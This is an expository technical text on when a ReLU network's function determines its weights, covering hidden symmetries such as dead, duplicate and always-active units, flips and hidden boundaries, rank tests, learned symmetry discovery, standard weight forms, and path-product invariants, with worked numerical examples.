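Rolnick and Körding's theorem applies only if the required crossings exist, and later work examined which architectures allow them. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) consider architectures with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they construct a network that can be matched by another network with generic weights only if the other is a reordered and rescaled copy.

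Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also treat layers that never get wider, but they give a sufficient condition on the weights instead of constructing an example. Under this condition, two networks that agree on just a chosen set of inputs, such as the region the data come from, must have the same weights up to order and scale, so they also agree on every other input. If a network that meets the condition generated the data, another network of the same architecture can therefore predict the data perfectly only if it has the same weights, up to order and scale.

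Grillo and Montúfar remove the restriction on widening layers by proving that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights. Earlier, in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) considered architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input.

The proof constructs networks with the required crossings. Within a bounded region of the input space, the first layer's boundaries are almost parallel and never meet. Each later layer's boundaries cross all the boundaries of the previous layer. The construction orients the units so that, at every input in the region, at least one unit in each layer is on, which keeps the earlier creases visible. Small changes to the weights preserve this arrangement, so it holds on an open set of weights.

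It remains to show that no other weights give the same function. Rolnick and Körding compare only networks that meet their assumptions, but a network that violates them might compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar show that, for generic weights, the function determines whether suitable versions of the assumptions hold, so every generic network that computes the same function meets them too. Generic weights also rule out flips in the last hidden layer. Non-generic weights form a set of lower dimension, and so do the functions they compute. These functions therefore cannot fill the set that the construction produces, and discarding them leaves an open set of identifiable weights.

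The case of a one-unit hidden layer is still open. Such a layer passes on only one number, so the boundaries of later layers can't cross in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a one-unit layer have no identifiable weights.

### "Some open set", "almost all weights" and "this trained network"

A theorem about almost all weights allows exceptions only on a set of zero volume, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability 1. A theorem about some open set is much weaker, because it guarantees only that all settings sufficiently close to some particular setting are identifiable, and these may be a tiny fraction of all weights.

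For polynomial activations the distinction matters less. As Grillo and Montúfar point out, if one generic setting of a polynomial network is identifiable, then all generic settings are. Deep ReLU networks don't work this way. Suppose a network has one input x, and a unit in its second hidden layer receives

ReLU(−x) − 5ReLU(x) − 1.

When x is positive, this equals −5x − 1, so the unit is off. When x is negative, the 5 multiplies zero. The 5 could therefore be any other positive number without changing the function. This weight can still vary a little after any small enough change to all the network's weights, so networks with this freedom also fill an open set. Rolnick and Körding observe that the same thing happens whenever a unit is off for all inputs that switch on a unit feeding into it. The example rules out a theorem about almost all weights for deep ReLU networks in general.

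Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open question. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the amount of redundancy varies across weight space. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues suggest that randomly initialized networks are more likely to have hidden symmetries as depth increases and less likely as width increases.

The theorems also differ in which alternative networks they exclude. Stock and Gribonval account for this by defining identifiability relative to a set of allowed weights and a set of inputs. For example, a sparse network might be the only sparse network that computes its function, even if many dense networks compute it too.

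| Theorem | Architecture | Which weights are identifiable | Among which alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan | One hidden layer | Almost all | All weights |
| Rolnick and Körding | Any depth | Those with visible, crossing boundaries, outside a set of measure zero | Weights that meet the same assumptions |
| Phuong and Lampert | Layers never get wider, input and hidden widths at least 2 | Some open set | Generic weights |
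| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Layers never get wider | Those that meet their condition | All weights |
| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden widths at least 2 | Some open set | All weights |

No entry in the table establishes whether a particular trained network is identifiable. For a deep network, that requires checking a theorem's conditions on the actual weights. Even the theorem for almost all weights may not cover a trained network, because training may favor the exceptional weights, as with tanh networks. Phuong and Lampert's abstract describes permutation and scaling as the only function-preserving weight transformations for their architectures. This is true of transformations that work for all weights, but a particular network can have others.

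For ReLU networks too, very different weights can give nearly the same function. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a result for networks of any depth with at least three units in the first hidden layer. It gives a sequence of networks whose functions approach zero uniformly, although any weights that compute those functions grow without limit. The later networks in the sequence compute nearly the same function as a network with all its weights at zero, but their weights are arbitrarily far from zero.

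### When every unit is needed but some weights are still free

For a single tanh layer, Sussmann's theorem implies that if no smaller network can compute a function, the weights are unique up to the order and signs of the hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the analogous result for ReLU networks, uniqueness up to order and rescaling, fails for every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer (including the input and output), and at least four units in the last hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of weights for which no unit can be removed, even if the remaining weights are free to change, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function, in ways that aren't rescalings.

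The freedom comes from two always-active units in the last hidden layer. The activations they receive are never negative, so positive incoming weights and biases keep them on for every input. Suppose they receive

k₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and k₂ = 3h₁ + h₂ + 1,

where h₁ and h₂ are now the activations of the layer before. ReLU changes neither number, so the two units form a small linear stage inside the ReLU layer. We can add a tenth of the second unit to the first, which then receives 1.3h₁ + 2.1h₂ + 1.1 and is still always on. If the units' outgoing weights to some output are v₁ and v₂, changing v₂ to v₂ − 0.1v₁ restores that output.

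Any invertible 2-by-2 matrix close enough to the identity works in the same way. The set of these matrices is four-dimensional, and positive rescaling accounts for two of those dimensions, leaving two dimensions of extra freedom.

Together, these units pass two independent combinations of the earlier activations to the outputs, which a single linear unit couldn't do, so they aren't redundant even though they have no boundary and create no crease. Grillo and Montúfar prove that no smaller network suffices by counting dimensions. Because of the extra freedom, the functions that these networks compute form a family with two dimensions fewer than the architecture can reach. Removing a unit from any hidden layer lowers the number of dimensions the architecture can reach by at least three, so smaller networks can't compute most functions in the family.

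Even when a deep network has no removable units, some freedom can remain in its weights. No one has yet classified this freedom in general, although *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) addresses the three-layer case.

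## Finding units that the function does not fix

In a particular ReLU network, the remaining freedom often comes from a few units that one can find by inspecting weights and activations. Some of these units are redundant, while others contribute to the function even though it only partly determines their weights.

### Dead and duplicate units

A dead unit never receives a positive input, so it always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function, and its incoming weights and bias can change freely as long as its input never becomes positive. If the network can receive any input x, the first layer can't contain a dead unit with nonzero incoming weights, because w·x + b is positive for some x. But later layers receive only non-negative numbers, so a second-layer unit whose input is −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1 is dead.

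A dead unit with n incoming weights, a bias and m outgoing weights has n + m + 1 free parameters. Every ReLU unit already has one free scale, so a dead unit has n + m more degrees of freedom than a live one.

Recording the largest input each unit receives over a large sample can identify candidate dead units. In later layers, a unit is certainly dead if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative. A unit that is off on all the training data gets no gradient from the loss, so only weight decay or some other penalty can change its parameters.

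Two ReLU units are duplicates if one's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. Suppose we add a third unit to the example network, with incoming weights (2, 4) and outgoing weight a₃. It outputs 2ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), so together with unit 1 it contributes (a₁ + 2a₃)ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂). The function determines the sum a₁ + 2a₃ but not the individual values of a₁ and a₃. Each output has its own such sum, so with m outputs there are m extra dimensions of freedom. We can find duplicates by dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by their combined length and looking for matches.

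### Always-active units form a linear stage

ReLU doesn't change the inputs of always-active units, so those in the same layer form a linear stage and can be mixed. Suppose a layer has ℓ such units, with incoming weights W, biases b and outgoing weights V. If h is the previous layer's activation vector, they contribute V(Wh + b) to the next layer. Replacing W, b and V with gW, gb and Vg⁻¹ preserves this contribution for any invertible ℓ × ℓ matrix g that keeps the new inputs gWh + gb non-negative. Any invertible g with non-negative entries meets this condition.

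The same mixing can leave the output unchanged on only some inputs. In the example network, the matrix g with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) preserves the output at (1, 1) and every other input where both units are active, but changes it at (1, −1), where unit 1 is off. So if a network receives only inputs that activate both units, we have no reason, based on its outputs, to prefer the original pair of units to the mixed pair.

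In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar count this freedom for a single ReLU layer with non-negative inputs. If the weights are generic and no unit can be removed, ℓ always-active units usually add ℓ² dimensions to the freedom to reorder and rescale. The matrix g contributes ℓ² dimensions, and the biases contribute ℓ more because the next layer's bias can absorb changes in them. Subtracting the ℓ dimensions that are ordinary rescalings leaves ℓ². For example, two always-active units add four dimensions, two from mixing and two from their biases.

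If a layer with m outputs and d inputs has m + 1 always-active units, the extra freedom instead has m² + m + d dimensions. All m + 1 units can be necessary because an always-active unit can't have negative incoming weights when its inputs can be any non-negative numbers. For example, no single always-active unit can compute x₁ − x₂, whatever its outgoing weight, but two can do it in many ways, such as (2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + 2x₂). A generic layer with no removable units has at most m + 1 always-active units, and never more than d.

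The conservation law for linear stages also applies to these units. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that gradient flow conserves WWᵀ + bbᵀ − VᵀV as long as the signs of the weights keep the units always active.

### Flipping units

Flipping a ReLU unit leaves behind a linear term, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, and something else in the network has to cancel that term. Other flips can do this, as in the earlier examples with three units. In general, if the units receive u, v and −u − v, the three linear terms add up to zero, so

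ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) + ReLU(−u − v) = ReLU(−u) + ReLU(−v) + ReLU(u + v).

In Ramakrishnan's three-unit network, the units receive x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1, which always add up to −4 instead of zero, so the flip moves the output bias from −6 to −10. For example, at (3, 3) the output is 4 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −2 before the flip and 0 + 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 after it.

Ramakrishnan points out that this network meets the conditions of a lemma by Grigsby and colleagues that was supposed to rule out hidden symmetries. The conditions can at best show that the only equivalent weights nearby are rescaled copies, so they do not rule out a flip, which moves the weights to a distant setting.

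For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Ramakrishnan's classification gives a complete test of whether two networks compute the same function. The test combines the units of both networks into one list and reverses the signs of the second network's outgoing weights and output bias. It then drops units with an outgoing weight of zero, moves the output of any unit with no incoming weights into the bias, and merges duplicates. The functions are equal if and only if the remaining units, if any, form pairs aReLU(z) − aReLU(−z), each equal to az, and these linear terms and the remaining bias add up to zero. For networks with several outputs, the test applies to each output separately.

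Such a pair can also occur within a single network, where it acts as one linear unit. Its boundary is arbitrary, because ReLU(z + t) − ReLU(−z − t) − t equals z for any number t. Both units switch on and off as the input varies, but the boundary where they switch cannot be determined from the function.

Always-active units can also absorb the linear terms. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that, for generic weights, no flip is possible if a layer has fewer always-active units than inputs and fewer than outputs. If the layer has as many always-active units as inputs, every combination of flips is possible.

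With ReLU, or with GELU, which obeys the same identity because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, we can flip any unit on its own if the network has a trainable linear path beside the layer. The output is then Vσ(Wx + b) + Lx + c. Flipping a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a requires adding aw to L and ab to c. If the example network has such a path, with L initially (0, 0), flipping unit 1 changes its incoming weights to (−1, −2) and L to (1, 2). At (1, −1), unit 1 now contributes 1, unit 2 contributes 8 and the path contributes −1, so the output is still 8. The function still determines the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, but it no longer determines on which side of the line unit 1 is active.

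With n units, the path allows 2ⁿ combinations of flips. A transformer's residual connection by itself doesn't allow these flips, because it adds its input unchanged and has no weights to adjust.

### Boundaries that a later layer hides

A first-layer unit can be necessary even though its activation boundary leaves no crease in the function. Take the example network's first layer, with activations h₁ and h₂, and add a second layer whose two units receive

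h₁ − h₂ − 1 and 2h₁ − h₂ − 4.

At unit 1's boundary, h₁ is zero, so both second-layer units receive negative inputs and are off. Unit 1 therefore has no effect on the output near its boundary. In general, a second-layer unit hides unit j's boundary if its weight from unit j is positive and its bias and other incoming weights are zero or negative. The boundary disappears from the function if every second-layer unit hides it.

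The hidden boundary can then move. For example, raising unit 1's bias from 0 to 1 makes it switch on earlier, and lowering the second-layer biases by 1 and 2 compensates. At (0, 3), h₁ rises from 6 to 7 while h₂ stays at 0, so the second-layer outputs are 5 and 8 as before. At (−½, 0), unit 1 used to be off and now outputs ½, but both second-layer units are still off. The boundary can lie on any line x₁ + 2x₂ = s where s ≤ 1. It can't go beyond that because the first unit in the second layer depends on unit 1's output as soon as x₁ + 2x₂ exceeds 1.

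So the function doesn't determine when unit 1 switches on, but it still determines the direction (1, 2). Where only unit 1 is on, each second-layer unit's boundary is parallel to unit 1's, and two parallel pieces of boundary are enough to determine the direction.

With a single second-layer unit, the function no longer fixes even the direction of a first-layer unit's incoming weights. If the second layer keeps only the unit that receives h₁ − h₂ − 1, the first-layer incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) can be replaced with (−2, 3) and (−3, 1) without changing the network's output at any input. The first new vector is the first old vector minus the second, and the second new vector is the second old vector negated. At the input (1, 2), for example, the old units output 5 and 1 and the new ones output 4 and 0, so the second-layer unit outputs 3 in both networks. For a first layer with n₁ units,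 Gegenfurtner and colleagues find 2^(n₁ − 1) such versions, counting the original, and in each of them the hidden boundary can also slide.

One can look for hidden boundaries in a trained network by checking the signs of the next layer's weights, or whether any next-layer unit is on at inputs near the boundary. Sliding a hidden boundary, unlike mixing always-active units, doesn't produce a quantity that gradient flow conserves.

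### What the signs of the weights reveal

For some networks, dead units, always-active units and hidden boundaries are the only exceptions. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove this for generic weights in networks with two hidden layers, where the first has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. The weights fail to be identifiable if and only if at least one of these is true:

- Some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead.
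- Some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
- Some first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, while all other weights and biases in the second layer are negative, so its boundary is hidden.

The signs of the weights are enough here because a first layer of this kind can output every non-negative vector. The total input to a second-layer unit with both positive and negative weights can therefore be positive or negative.

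The theorem also gives the share of weights that are identifiable, because all combinations of signs are equally common in a ball around zero. For hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, the share lies between

1 − n₂2^(−n₁) − n₁2^(−n₁n₂) and (1 − 2^(−n₁−1))^n₂.

With two hidden layers of width 10 and at least 10 inputs, these bounds are about 99.0% and 99.5%. Counting the sign patterns directly gives 99.03%, so the true share is close to the lower bound. Exceptions are common in very narrow networks. With two units in each hidden layer, 34 of the 64 sign patterns of the second layer's weights and biases (53%) give identifiable weights.

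These figures describe random weights. For a trained network one should check the signs directly, which takes almost no time.

With a third hidden layer, the signs of a unit's weights and bias are no longer enough to tell whether it is always active. Suppose two second-layer units output k₁ = ReLU(1 − h₁ − 2h₂) and k₂ = ReLU(2 − 3h₁ − h₂). Then k₁ is at most 1 and k₂ is at most 2, so a third-layer unit that receives 5 − k₁ − k₂ always receives at least 2. It is always active even though its weights and bias have different signs. Gegenfurtner and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that a network can have extra freedom even when each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own. To find such units, one can compute a lower bound on each unit's input by starting with its bias and adding each negative weight times the largest activation it can multiply.

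For generic weights in the two-hidden-layer networks above, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that decides whether two networks compute the same function. But if the first layer can be wider than the input, the problem is coNP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a known way to turn a graph into a ReLU network whose output exceeds a threshold only if the graph contains a certain pattern. Adding a ReLU unit that subtracts the threshold gives a network that outputs zero everywhere if and only if the pattern is absent.

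### A rank test for continuous freedom

A numerical test can detect continuous freedom in the parameters even when its cause is unknown. The test computes the derivative of each output with respect to every weight and bias at many inputs. These derivatives form a matrix with one row for each output at each input and one column for each parameter. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent ways small parameter changes affect the outputs.

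Grillo and Montúfar prove that the largest possible rank is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, provided there are at least two inputs and every hidden layer has at least two units. A network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and biases has 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 parameters, so its largest rank should be 7. For a hidden unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a, the derivatives with respect to the incoming weights and bias are ax₁, ax₂ and a where the unit is on. The derivative with respect to a is w·x + b, a combination of the other three, so each unit contributes three independent columns instead of four. The missing column corresponds to the unit's free scale. The two units contribute six independent columns, and the output bias contributes the seventh.

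Here are the ranks for the example network with biases added and set to zero, and for some variations:

| Network and inputs | Rank |
|---|---|
| Original weights, inputs from the whole plane | 7 |
| Unit 2's outgoing weight set to zero | 5 |
| Unit 2 replaced by a duplicate of unit 1 | 4 |
| Original weights, only inputs where unit 2 is off | 4 |
| Original weights, only inputs where both units are on | 3 |

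In the last row the network is linear, so its outputs depend on only three numbers (two slopes and a constant). The rank is four below the maximum, which matches the count of 2² for two always-active units.

A low rank is meaningful only with enough inputs, since the rank can't exceed the number of rows. The inputs also have to reach all the regions where units switch on, or an active unit will appear dead. A rank that reaches the maximum proves that the weights have no continuous freedom beyond rescaling. It doesn't rule out flips, because no small change of weights turns one orientation into the other. Ramakrishnan's network reaches the maximum rank even though its weights aren't unique.

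The rank can also overstate the freedom. The duplicate units in the table lower it by three, but only one of the three extra dimensions is exact, the one that changes how the outgoing weights are divided between the two units. The other two come from moving the two units' boundaries, which initially coincide, in opposite directions. This changes the output only in a thin strip between the boundaries, so it doesn't appear in derivatives taken at fixed inputs outside the strip.

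### How depth and width affect random networks

Grigsby and colleagues applied the rank test to randomly initialized networks with one output. They used 5,000 weight settings for each architecture and 100 times as many inputs as the largest possible rank. In the main experiment, the number of inputs equaled the width of the hidden layers. The share of networks with full rank was:

| Inputs and hidden width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
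|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The sign count above gives about 85% for two hidden layers of width 5 with five inputs, but this is a rough comparison because a finite sample of inputs can underestimate the rank.

Widening the networks helped only when the number of inputs also increased. When the researchers kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share with full rank fell slightly. They suggest that boundaries are more likely to cross in a higher-dimensional input space, and these crossings reveal the weights between layers. They also suggest that activations vary more in deeper networks, so units are more likely to be dead and later layers are more likely to erase detail from earlier ones.

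Neither dead units nor pairs of units that are never on together fully explain the results. In the networks where full rank was common, the ranks clustered at values about one layer width apart. A dead unit should lower the rank by twice the width, and a pair that is never on together should lower it by 1. Grigsby and colleagues do not explain the spacing. They also measured only untrained networks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much freedom remains after training.

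### Freedom that exists only on the data

A network's weight symmetries depend on which inputs one considers. The example network's weights are identifiable over the whole plane, but on the wedge where both units are on, its hidden layer is a linear stage, which allows more symmetries. Someone who cares only about a network's behavior on realistic inputs has to accept the extra symmetries that this restriction brings.

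A linear relation among activations also gives such freedom. If h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on all the data, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the incoming weights of a unit in the next layer doesn't change that unit's input on the data. For a single ReLU unit, it is sometimes enough for the relation to hold on the inputs where the unit is on. Grigsby and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the unit's boundary in activation space can then rotate without changing the unit's output.

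With few enough examples, there is always extra freedom. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) constructs it for a layer with H hidden units and k examples, where H is larger than k. The construction starts with k units whose activations on the k examples form an invertible matrix. The incoming and outgoing weights of the other H − k units can then be changed in any way, because the outgoing weights of the chosen units can be solved for to restore the original outputs. With n inputs and m outputs, this gives (H − k)(n + m) dimensions of freedom.

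Suppose the only example for the example network is (1, 1), where the units output 3 and 2. If we change unit 2's incoming weights to (2, 1) and its outgoing weight to 1, it contributes 3 to the output. To keep the output at 7, unit 1 must contribute the remaining 4, so its outgoing weight becomes 4/3. We could choose all three of unit 2's weights freely, as the formula predicts. But at (1, −1), the output falls from 8 to 1.

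Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for smooth activations, every symmetry on k examples in a large class is a sequence of such small adjustments, each altering at most k + 1 units. The class contains every symmetry that can grow smoothly from no change and that affects only a bounded set of weight settings within the region where the chosen units' activations stay invertible.

The construction applies only when there are fewer examples than hidden units. It matters for small batches and short texts, but a full training set usually has far more examples than a layer has units. Dead units, always-active units and linear relations can still leave freedom on large datasets.

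### Learning symmetries by training

Zhao and colleagues also train a neural network to find symmetries in another network's weights. It takes those weights, a batch of data and a group element that specifies how far to move, and it outputs new weights. One training objective penalizes any first-order change in the other network's outputs. Another requires that applying two group elements in turn has the same effect as applying their product. A third term sets the typical size of the moves, because leaving the weights unchanged would satisfy the first two.

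On small networks, the method recovered known one-parameter families of symmetries, including changes of basis in a linear network and positive rescalings in a ReLU network. It also found changes to the first and last weight matrices of a three-layer tanh network that nearly preserved the outputs on 24 inputs while the middle matrix stayed fixed. Such changes had to exist because the two matrices contain 96 weights and the network produces only 48 output numbers on those inputs. It was harder to learn changes that stay accurate over a finite distance.

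The method worked better when it searched a small part of a network instead of all of it. In a ReLU network with 88 weights, the output error was 5.8 times smaller when the method could change only the 10 weights into and out of one hidden unit than when it could change all the weights by a similar amount.

The largest test used Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. For a fixed text of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), the method changed one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias in a feed-forward block and adjusted the outgoing weights of 16 other units to compensate. The model's output scores drifted about 129 times less than under a random weight change of similar size. Without the compensation, the drift was 49 times larger than with it. Successive moves combined more consistently when training included the first-order conditions, with an error of 0.058%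 of the distance moved, compared with 0.321% without them.

The median change was just 0.069% of the selected weights, and the researchers trained the method to preserve the scores only on that one text. They also decided in advance which unit would move and which would compensate, following the pattern of their explicit construction. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a known kind of symmetry inside a large model. Finding an unknown kind there would be harder because the search would also have to choose the weights.

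## Putting weights into a standard form

Even when a ReLU network is identifiable, its function determines its weights only up to the order and positive scaling of its neurons, so a measurement on the raw weights can reflect an arbitrary choice of order or scale. One remedy is to convert the weights to a standard form before measuring, using a rule that picks one representative from each orbit. Two networks that differ only by reordering and rescaling then end up with identical weights.

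### Building the standard form

For a ReLU layer, divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weights, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same length. Then sort the units by a stated rule, such as largest outgoing weight first. The table does this for the example network and for the equivalent copy that appeared earlier, with its units swapped and rescaled:

| Network | Incoming and outgoing weights | Incoming length | Standard incoming weights | Standard outgoing weight | Place |
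|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) and 1 | 2.236 | (0.447, 0.894) | 2.236 | Second |
| Original | (3, −1) and 2 | 3.162 | (0.949, −0.316) | 6.325 | First |
| Copy | (6, −2) and 1 | 6.325 | (0.949, −0.316) | 6.325 | First |
| Copy | (3, 6) and ⅓ | 6.708 | (0.447, 0.894) | 2.236 | Second |

Both networks have the same standard form. At (1, 1) its units output 0.632 and 1.342, and the network's output is still 4 + 3 = 7.

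Rescaling one layer of a deep network changes the incoming weights of the next, so Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, works from the first hidden layer to the last. Suppose a second-layer unit receives h₁ + 2h₂ − 7. Once the first layer is in standard form, the unit's incoming weights become 2.236 and 6.325, with length 6.708. Dividing by that length gives weights of 0.333 and 0.943 and a bias of −1.043. The output layer keeps its scale, since no later layer could compensate for a change.

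In standard form, a unit's incoming weights are a vector of length one perpendicular to the unit's boundary, and the size of the bias is the distance from the origin to that boundary. If the bias is positive, the unit is on at the origin.

A tanh unit has no free scale, so its weights keep their lengths, but we have to fix its sign. With one output, we can require every outgoing weight to be positive. If a tanh version of the example network has units (−3, 1) and (1, 2) with outgoing weights −2 and 1, flipping the first unit changes its incoming weights to (3, −1) and its outgoing weight to 2. All eight equivalent settings of that network lead to the same standard form.

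Two networks with the same standard form always compute the same function. The converse holds only if the weights are identifiable, so we have to deal with redundant units first. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) uses such a form in a proof. The form requires incoming weights of length one, nonzero outgoing weights and a different boundary for every unit, and includes a separate linear term for what remains when two opposite units merge.

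Fixing the scale removes one free parameter per hidden unit, which leaves S − H for a network with S parameters and H hidden units. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, show that this count determines how the number of functions needed to approximate, within an error ε, every function an architecture can compute with bounded weights grows as ε shrinks. The number grows like 1/ε to the power S − H, provided the hidden layers have at least two units. The example network with biases has S = 9 and H = 2, so a ten times smaller error requires about 10⁷ times as many functions, rather than the 10⁹ that counting all nine parameters would suggest.

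### Choices and failures

Sorting is the unstable step. If two units have outgoing weights of 5.00 and 5.01, one training update can reverse their order, and both units will then appear to have changed completely in an entry-by-entry comparison. Kutomanov finds the same instability in sorting by weights, by biases and by activation statistics.

Any rule for ordering a layer's units must sometimes switch the order of two units with different weights, even when the weights change only gradually. Suppose two units gradually trade weights and are never equal along the way. The layer has the same two sets of weights at the start and the end, so the rule must put the same set first both times. But that set now belongs to the other unit, so the order of the units must have switched somewhere along the way. For this reason, people who compare two networks usually match their units directly instead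 of sorting each network separately.

Sign rules can also make the standard form jump. If we require a tanh unit's first incoming weight to be positive, incoming weights of (0.01, 2) stay as they are but (−0.01, 2) becomes (0.01, −2), although the two units were nearly identical. With only one output, requiring a positive outgoing weight is safer, because the signs then flip only when the outgoing weight passes through zero, where the unit has almost no effect. With several outputs, every sign rule has harmful jumps, because a unit's weights can gradually turn into their negatives without the unit ever becoming negligible.

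Normalization fails in a different way for units with almost no incoming weight, by turning a negligible difference between them into a large one. Take two ReLU units with bias 1 and incoming weights (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001). Both output about 1 on inputs of ordinary size. After normalization, their incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and both biases are 1,000. Kutomanov leaves a unit unscaled if its incoming weights are exactly zero.

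Including the bias in the length solves this, since (0.001, 0, 1) and (0, 0.001, 1) are nearly parallel. But the length then depends on the origin chosen for the inputs. Consider a unit with incoming weights (1, 0), no bias and outgoing weight 2, and another with incoming weights (0, 1), bias −10 and outgoing weight 1. Their standard outgoing weights are 2 and 1 if the lengths exclude the biases, but 2 and 10.05 if the lengths include the biases, which reverses the ranking. Measuring the second input from 10 instead of 0 would remove the second unit's bias and reverse the ranking again.

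One can also scale each unit's outgoing weights to length one and multiply its incoming weights by the original length. The example's units become (1, 2) and (6, −2), each with outgoing weight 1. This form is convenient for studying what a unit contributes to later layers, and it fails only for units that contribute almost nothing.

A standard form is meant for measurement, and converting a network to it before further training can change the result of that training. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that two rescaled copies of a network can compute very different functions after a single step of gradient descent. For example, suppose a network with one ReLU unit is trained on the input 1 with a target of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. One step moves the output from 1 to 1.02 if both weights are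 1, but from 1 to 2.00 if the incoming weight is 10 and the outgoing weight is 0.1.

### What survives rescaling

Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the following unchanged:

- the direction of its incoming weights
- its activation boundary
- the set of inputs on which it fires
- the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights
- its activation times its outgoing weights, which is its contribution to the next layer

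The size of its activation and the length of its incoming weights do change, and so can any ranking based on them. The networks in this table all compute the same function:

| Change to unit 1 | Activations at (1, 1) | Incoming lengths | Outgoing weights | Contributions at (1, 1) | Products of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 | 2.24 and 3.16 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 2.24 and 6.32 |
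| Incoming weights doubled | 6 and 2 | 4.47 and 3.16 | ½ and 2 | 3 and 4 | 2.24 and 6.32 |
| Incoming weights divided by 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.75 and 3.16 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 2.24 and 6.32 |

Unit 1 is the more active unit in the first two networks but not in the third. It has the longer incoming weight vector only in the second, and the larger outgoing weight only in the third. Removing the less active unit would remove unit 2 from the original network and unit 1 from the third, even though unit 2 makes the larger contribution in all three.

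In deeper layers, some of these quantities also depend on how the units below are scaled. Suppose a second-layer unit has incoming weights (1, 2). If we double the activation of the first unit below it and halve the corresponding weight to compensate, the weights become (½, 2), which is a different direction. The unit's total input is the same as before, so its boundary and firing set in the input space don't change.

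Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) prove in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that reordering and rescaling also preserve the rank of the whole network's matrix of output derivatives, the same rank that detects continuous freedom in the weights. For almost all weights, this rank depends only on which units fire on which inputs. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the rank on a fixed batch of inputs fell during training.

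### Products of weights along paths

One can also use coordinates that rescaling doesn't affect, instead of choosing a representative. Stock and Gribonval multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies its incoming weights by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c, so the product along any path through the unit stays the same. For biases, they multiply each unit's bias by the weights along each path from that unit to an output.

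The example network has four paths. Those through unit 1 have products 1 and 2, and those through unit 2 have products 6 and −2. Each path whose unit is on contributes its product times the input where it starts, and the output is the sum of these contributions. At (1, 1) this gives 1 + 2 + 6 − 2 = 7, and at (1, −1), where only unit 2 is on, it gives 6 + 2 = 8. So as long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in the path products, though not in the weights.

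The products alone don't determine the weights up to scale. If we change unit 1's incoming weights to (−1, −2) and its outgoing weight to −1, its products are still 1 and 2, but it fires on the opposite side of its boundary. Stock and Gribonval prove that the path products and the signs of the weights are enough together, provided every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming and one nonzero outgoing weight. Reordering the units still permutes the paths.

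The drawback of path products is that there are so many of them. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has 89,400 weights but 78.4 million complete paths. The path norm, the square root of the sum of the squared products, summarizes them in one number. To compute it without listing every path, one squares every weight, removes the biases and activation functions, feeds in a 1 at every input, and takes the square root of the sum of the outputs. For the example, this gives √(5·1 + 10·4) = 6.71.

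Measures described as scale-invariant can be invariant to different kinds of rescaling. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that it lists as scale-invariant, the path norm and the product of the layers' largest singular values. The product is unchanged if we rescale a whole layer by one factor, but not if we rescale a single unit. Dividing unit 1's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product from 7.1 to 32.3, while the path norm stays at 6.71.

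### Weight decay balances each unit

Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weight decay penalty even though it leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have length p and its outgoing weights have length q. If we multiply the incoming weights by c > 0 and divide the outgoing weights by c, the sum of their squares becomes c²p² + q²/c². This is smallest when c² = q/p, which makes both lengths equal to √(pq) and the sum equal to 2pq. In the example, this rescaling makes both lengths 1.50 for unit 1 and 2.51 for unit 2, and it lowers the sum of squared weights from 20 to 17.1.

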